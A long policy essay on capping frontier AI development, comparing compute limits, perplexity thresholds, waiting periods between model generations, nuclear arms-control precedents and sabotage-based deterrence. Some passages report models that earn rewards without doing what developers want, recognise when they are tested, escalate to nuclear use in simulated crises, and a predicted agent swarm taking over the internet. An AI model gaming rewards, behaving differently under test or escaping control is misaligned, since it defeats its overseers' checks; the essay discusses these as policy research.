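IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than to extra compute alone, but also calls compute an important foundation for AI research. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributes the steep improvement in its models in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. This suggests that researchers with fewer chips would make slower progress.

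Pachocki also gives a reason to expect the opposite. AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and AI systems might find many of them at once, perhaps as early as 2027. Finding an insight that somebody could have had ten years ago doesn't require a larger data centre. McCandlish likewise expects AI to speed up algorithmic research even if training runs hardly grow.

China is the nearest thing to a test, because its companies have long been short of advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about six or seven months behind the American frontier. Some train on the outputs of American models, and all of them can copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved. The article puts the gap without this help at 13 or 14 months. So the chip shortage has held Chinese companies back less than one might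 expect, largely because they could copy American companies that had more chips. Under a cap that applied to everyone, no company would be ahead for others to copy.

A cap on total research compute seems much more likely to slow algorithmic progress than a cap on the size of each run, because it would also limit small experiments. Under a per-run cap, a company that can use 10^27 FLOP a year could still do a thousand separate runs of 10^24. It might even experiment more than before, since it would have no giant model to train.

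### Counting chips

A limit on chips restricts large training runs, small experiments and the number of AI agents a company can run at once. It also lengthens breakout time, which a limit on training compute hardly affects. If a government keeps 100,000 H100s and promises not to use them together, it could reach 10^26 FLOP within twelve days of breaking its promise. With 1,000 H100s, it would need more than three years. These times assume that engineers have the code and data ready and that the chips work well together.

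A limit on chips would be crude, because chips that answer students' questions would count the same as chips that train the next frontier model. A limit low enough to stop the training could take away services that a billion people use. The count would also need a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because each new generation of chips is more powerful. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production.

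A narrower version would cap only the computing that companies devote to AI research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, favours this over limits on what models can do. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that officials deciding whether a particular model is too risky can't avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing that risk is immature. Inspectors enforcing a cap on research compute would instead have to judge which computing was research and which was ordinary service to customers. A company could disguise experiments as customers' requests, but misjudging how some chips were used is less serious than misjudging whether a model is safe.

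### Measuring ability by how well a model predicts text

Limits on a model's abilities avoid the decay problem in principle, because they would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took. They need an agreed measure of ability, and on 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity.

During the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47%. (The typical value here is a geometric average, and the conversion assumes natural logarithms, which are the usual choice.)

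OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that the company's models developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking proofs. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

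Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a broader proposal eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, because even a system that shared human values could become too intelligent for people to control. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

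Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity has no human equivalent, so somebody would have to decide which score was too far beyond people.

Kaplan thinks perplexity is an excellent research tool but a poor limit, mainly because it covers only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers, can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

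| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 for capability.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on perplexity could make AI less safe by pushing companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards contain mistakes, a model can learn to earn rewards without doing what its developers want. Anthropic's larger recent models also behave slightly better on its automated tests for misalignment. The average score for bad behaviour was 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that more pretraining helps because, as Kaplan notes,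 models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Companies also test on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar objection from Microsoft's AI chief, that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. A shared test might make them comparable but could be easy to game. A company that wanted to look less advanced could exclude text resembling the test from its training data, which would worsen its score without making the model much weaker elsewhere.

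A limit on perplexity still has one advantage over a limit on compute, which is that better algorithms don't weaken it. If a company finds a way to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a limit at 0.70 still applies. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made this argument in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But perplexity can miss progress from later stages of training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when almost all its progress came from those stages. The scores have fallen quickly since, so the measure would have been nearly useless in 2024 but might work better now.

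Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and assessors inside the companies. A combination is harder to game than one number, but it is also harder for two governments to write into a treaty, because they can disagree about each measure.

### A waiting period between generations

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive faster than the last, leaving people less and less time to check it.

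Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and on 30 November set out principles for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, assessors inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous models. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much stronger model during that time to make future models more capable, but could use it for safety work. Amodei gives no figures for how capable a model must be before the government should step in.

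A simple calculation shows what such a wait would do. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast, and the company must wait w months before using it. It keeps working at the old speed in the meantime, so the wait costs

w × (1 − 1/s) months per generation

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a three-month wait would add a month and a half per generation. If it made research ten times as fast, the wait would add 2.7 months. This is an attractive feature, because the rule would cost little while AI helps only a little and would bite hardest when progress was about to run away. (The formula assumes that finishing the next model at the old speed would take longer than the wait.)

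Lifland used a more detailed model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In this model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain. Even if they are roughly right, the delay would be far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks researchers need. It would be shorter still if companies could avoid the rule by presenting one large improvement as several small ones.

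Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If postponing one large run by six weeks changes so little, a compute cap that covers only large runs may miss much of what drives progress.

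Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the company is the only source for both the original and the new training dates, and that it decides which work counts as safety. Likewise, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, it could not tell whether its rivals were doing anything similar.

Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. ChinaTalk's estimates weaken the usual objection to slowing down alone. If Chinese companies rely on American progress for about half of their position, they would slow down too, though probably by less. But a lead of six or seven months is much shorter than the many years of delay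 Lifland has in mind, so for a delay that long the two countries would have to slow down together.

### What the American restrictions of 2026 delayed

The United States has restricted AI twice this year, and these restrictions offer some evidence about delay. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a licensing system that has emerged in practice.

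The government showed that it could quickly take a frontier model off the market. But the models were gone for only 19 days, and withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop its developer from training the next one. A longer hold might slow rivals more than the developer. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

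The other restriction applies to compute. Since 19 November, companies have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to get access to Nvidia chips they could not import. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

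If that forecast is right, cutting off compute would delay one company's next major release by six months or more, far longer than the 19 days for which Anthropic's models were unavailable. The delay would also be evidence that a chip shortage slows all of development, including the search for better algorithms. But the forecast comes from people whose motives are unknown, and by 5 December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Washington may grant some licences, and Chinese chipmakers may supply part of what Moonshot loses. Moonshot can also keep learning from its competitors' newer models, which it could not do if an agreement had slowed those competitors too.

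## Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold for AI?

Most of the evidence that rivals can limit a dangerous technology comes from nuclear weapons. Using it to argue for limits on AI takes roughly five premises:

1. Rivals share a catastrophe that neither wants.
2. The danger depends on a scarce physical input.
3. Few actors matter, and governments control them.
4. Outsiders can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.
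5. Others would see a violation in time to respond.

None of these premises held perfectly for nuclear weapons. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors for years, and SALT limited launchers because neither side could count the other's warheads. For the comparison to hold, AI only has to meet the premises about as well as nuclear weapons did.

Many of the works Hatz reviews don't depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons. They borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, draw lessons from past failures, or show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't support the argument that limits on AI would work because limits on missiles did.

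### A shared catastrophe

Officials in China and the United States have voiced some of the same fears about AI. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. In the summer of 2026, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Even David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council and thinks the fears are exaggerated, said in May 2025 that AI growing beyond human control was a legitimate worry. His remark is quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that praises him.

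But AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima, and several works in Hatz's review contrast the agreement about nuclear danger after 1945 with the disagreement about AI today. Lonergan adds that China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, a fear Washington does not share.

AI also seems to offer the winner a prize, whereas few people expected to gain anything from an all-out nuclear war. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). To see how much the prize matters, suppose, using invented values, that winning the race is worth 100 to a government, losing it −50, a catastrophe that hits both sides −1,000, and mutual restraint 0.

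| Government's chance of winning | Value of racing without a catastrophe | Restraint is better if the risk of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | Zero |
| 50% | 25 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 70 | 6.5% |

With these values, a government that expects to win will race unless it believes the risk of catastrophe is above 6.5%, and nobody can measure that risk to within a few percentage points. A government that expects to lose prefers restraint even if there is no risk, provided the agreement does not leave it permanently behind.

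The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed because of that proviso. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control the raw materials for bombs and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The whole world knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Since knowing about Hiroshima was not enough to produce agreement in 1946, the lack of a comparable AI disaster may matter less than it seems. But the United States and China might agree on limits only after both have AI systems that frighten them, which is later than most supporters of a cap would like.

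### A scarce input, and weights that anyone can copy

Advanced chips look even easier to control than nuclear equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield also expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

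Belfield said the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Algorithms have since improved a great deal, and according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. The IAEA, by contrast, has kept its threshold for highly enriched uranium at 25 kg for decades, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. The compute needed for a given AI ability may fall sixfold a year. If the uranium threshold had to shrink that fast, inspectors would be looking for about 4 kg after one year and 120 grams after three.

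Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen model weights can also be copied and passed to any number of people, and the owner still has them. Often theft isn't even necessary, since MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that Chinese companies publish almost all their models for anyone to download and modify. Secrecy is also unlikely to last long. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord, in a 2022 study that Hatz summarises, concludes that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak about as quickly even with that level of security.

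A copied model still needs chips to run. A few servers may be enough for one copy, but running thousands of agents at once requires a data centre. For now, the premise holds fairly well for training the next frontier model and for using any model on a large scale. It fails for small-scale misuse of models that are already public, which a cap on training would not affect.

### Companies, governments and systems that answer to neither

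Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. Governments can make those companies obey. Anthropic withdrew its Fable model from public use under the American export-control order of June, and in mid-July the government was still restricting the more capable Mythos to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

Some AI companies are asking for rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios story, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was no path forward without regulation, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI.

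But governments started the nuclear programmes and owned the results. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, whose 2023 article Fujimoto and Benz discuss, point out that private companies are leading AI development and competing for first place. What is good for a company in that position may not be good for its country. A government that dismantled a warhead lost no customers or tax revenue, whereas a strict limit on AI would hurt some of the world's most valuable companies and annoy a great many of their users. That may be why requests for regulation have had so little effect. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves.

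Private ownership makes limits harder to impose, but governments have limited privately made technologies before. Chemical companies made CFCs, and governments used national laws to limit them under the Montreal Protocol. Private companies also run nuclear power stations. Hatz finds the research on domestic AI safety rules, which often draws on nuclear power and aviation, quite optimistic. One borrowed idea is "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that a risk stays below a set level, rather than requiring the regulator to prove danger.

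Rules for companies cannot solve the problem of an AI system that has already escaped human control. Hotlines, treaties and penalties work only if someone on the other side can answer a call, keep a promise or fear punishment. In September Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. If he is right, a hotline could help governments coordinate their response, but they would have nobody to negotiate with. Limits on the people building AI systems could still help, but they would have to work before a system escaped.

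### Telling the permitted from the forbidden

Nuclear negotiators could rely on a physical difference between civilian and military uses. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons use about 90%, so a country could accept inspectors and still run its power stations. AI has no comparable physical difference. A model that finds software flaws for a bank to fix can also find flaws for a thief to exploit, and the same chips can train a model or run one that answers customers' questions.

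Fujimoto and Benz point out that the inspectors who measured neutrons from Soviet missiles had an objective standard that any trained expert could check. They find no comparable standard for detecting a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

A model's behaviour is also a poor guide to whether it is safe. In experiments that Fujimoto and Benz cite, language models played national leaders in simulated crises. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but some escalated suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. An inspector who had watched only a few of these games could easily have judged the models safe. The first experiments used very old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but a 2025 study of 12 newer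 ones had similar results.

Hickey (2024), drawing on the INF Treaty, proposes designing AI systems so that outsiders can tell restricted ones from permitted ones. Nobody has shown how to do this for a general-purpose model, and a developer could presumably modify the model after an inspection.

Regulators could also avoid the question by limiting the size of training runs. Belfield observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high compute threshold would affect almost no one else. The limit would be practical to enforce because inspectors would only need to know how large a run was. But a cap would make up for the failure of the premise by giving up some of AI's benefits, since it would stop a large model for medical research as well as one for hacking.

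### Seeing a violation in time

Mauricio Baker made the best-known case for optimism in 2023. After studying where nuclear verification had succeeded and failed, Baker argued that the difficulties of verification for AI could be reduced to a level governments had managed before, if they focused on things inspectors can check, such as chips, and developed the methods and institutions in advance. As of 2026, inspectors could count chips in declared data centres, but the most useful tools for checking what those chips compute still needed years of work. Baker may well be right about what is possible, but governments have so far done little to develop those methods and institutions.

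The amount of warning inspectors need depends on how fast AI could advance once it does AI research by itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that in most projections, going from fully automated research to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) takes months to years. The researcher David Abecassis argues that it might take days to weeks. If Abecassis is right, even daily inspections would leave governments too little time to agree on a response.

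Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem and made breakout slower. A limit on chips might do the same for AI, so whether this premise holds depends partly on the agreement's terms. It also depends on timing, because the limit would have to take effect before AI can improve itself quickly with the chips that remain.

### Who wants limits, and who does not

Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, want a binding halt. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts an earlier call for one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Time* magazine in 2023. He wanted an international moratorium and said its members should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that violated it. People who hold this view think the chance of catastrophe is high enough to outweigh nearly everything AI could offer in the meantime. If they are right, most objections about lost revenue or national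 advantage look minor, but their opponents doubt this claim most.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the US and Chinese governments to talk about risk without negotiating. Each side would share how it tests models and reduces dangers, and would adopt safety measures because it thought them sensible, not in exchange for concessions. Chip exports and China's open models would stay off the agenda. They blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting partly on who attended, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political officials. Lonergan makes a similarly modest case for confidence-building measures in War on the Rocks. Such talks are easier to start and could make later limits possible, but they would not by themselves stop either country from doing what it wanted.

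Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, takes a middle position. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would tighten export controls at the same time.

David Sacks opposes rules like those Amodei proposes because he thinks they would slow the United States down. In August he said, "China's gonna win if we do this." He also calls them "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance but small ones could not. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

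The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against a rule that covers only the largest training runs. Belfield argues that compliance would cost frontier developers a small fraction of their development spending, and that smaller developers would be exempt. But regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies, so Sacks's objection would become stronger over time. The largest companies are asking for rules, which is consistent with both his suspicion and their own explanation that none of them can safely slow down alone.

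The Trump administration rejects international regulation but accepts talks with China. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. A week earlier, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had said that more advanced AI would require "new areas of risk management", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). These statements leave room for exchanging information but very little room for a cap.

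Chinese state media have rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September. Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The foreign ministry was less direct. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together, which does not rule out a slowdown on other terms. China also favours international institutions for AI and has proposed a new world organisation to promote cooperation.

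Beijing was angry that Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on a slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like on those terms. Those terms have the same weakness as the Baruch Plan, since the country that is behind would have to accept staying behind. Chip controls may still be good policy for other reasons, such as slowing China's military, but they make it harder for China to agree to a joint limit.

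### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that can't agree on limits might still enforce them on each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to do this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because every country would expect this, none would try.

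*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes ways a state could sabotage a rival's AI programme, from cyberattacks and corrupting its models to destroying data centres or chip factories. It cites precedents including Allied sabotage of the Nazi bomb programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja think the clearest trigger for such sabotage would be a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement.

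Despite its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a country practising MAIM attacks a rival's AI project before it succeeds. This doesn't require the rival's consent or, at first, a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years and push countries towards inspections, because each would want to show that its projects were not worth attacking.

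In Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, three RAND researchers object that a country which stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme gets sabotaged. Iklé made the same complaint about weak responses to cheating, and a simple calculation shows its force. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to a government, the attempt costs 50, and rivals stop it with probability s. Trying is worth

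(1 − s) × 1,000 − 50

which is positive unless s is above 95%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down, and that its rivals could escalate further. That adds to the cost of trying, but it also moves everyone closer to open conflict.

Critics also doubt that rivals would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack a project that was nowhere near one. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also questions whether victims could tell who had attacked them. They reply that this hardly matters, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. They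 concede that progress is hard to observe, but say the difficulty comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, but a policy that makes preventive attacks seem normal could also make them more frequent.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies make their systems very hard to hack, states could threaten rival AI projects only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a major escalation. But a company that stays open to sabotage by foreign governments such as China's may find it hard to stop criminals from stealing its model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the security level thought likely to stop organised cybercriminals.

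In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less encouraging now. The strikes damaged Iran's plants, but inspectors no longer know where its enriched uranium is, and copies of model weights would be much easier to hide than uranium. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons, so an attack on its data centres would be far more dangerous. MAIM is a fairly convincing prediction of what frightened governments might do, but it looks worse than an inspected agreement as a way to keep AI limited for many years. It might be the only option if nobody will sign such an agreement.

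### What enforcing a cap would cost

The most obvious drawback of a cap is that it delays the good that more capable AI would do. Suppose such AI would save two million lives a year, for instance through better medicine, and a cap delays it by ten years. The delay would then lose 20 million lives. If a catastrophe would kall all eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, as long as it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by eight billion). If AI would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths, the reduction would have to be more than 2.5 points.

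These numbers are invented and cover only people alive today. They suggest that a fairly small reduction in risk could justify a long delay, but only if researchers and governments use the time to make AI safer.

Nuclear inspections largely avoided surveillance of the public. Hardly any private person owns enriched uranium, so inspectors could watch a limited number of plants and leave everyone else alone. The draft AI treaty would require monitoring for anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, which could include universities and fairly small companies. It would also restrict research, and inspectors would interview researchers about their work. Technology can reduce some of this intrusion. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send coded challenges to random chips and learn only whether each one is in use, not what it is computing. No such technology can show whether a researcher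 has had a prohibited idea, so the research ban would remain the most intrusive part of the treaty.

An enforcing body would also hold a lot of power. It could decide who may train advanced models, and its leading members might exempt themselves or use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could block each other on the council, which would protect those two countries from abuse, but not others. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it divided the world into countries that may have the bomb and countries that may not. Hatz notes the same concern about proposals for a club of advanced states that controls AI chips.

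Supporters of a cap can reply that a race would concentrate power too, perhaps more, because one company or government might end up with AI far more capable than anyone else's and no council to restrain it. This reply is strong if a single winner is likely without a cap. It is weaker if AI would otherwise spread among many companies and countries, because the enforcing body could then have more power over AI than anyone else. An agreement could lower that risk by limiting the body to counting chips and checking large training runs, giving smaller countries a vote, and making its powers expire unless members renew them. But expiry would give companies a date to prepare for, and inspectors with narrow powers would miss more violations.
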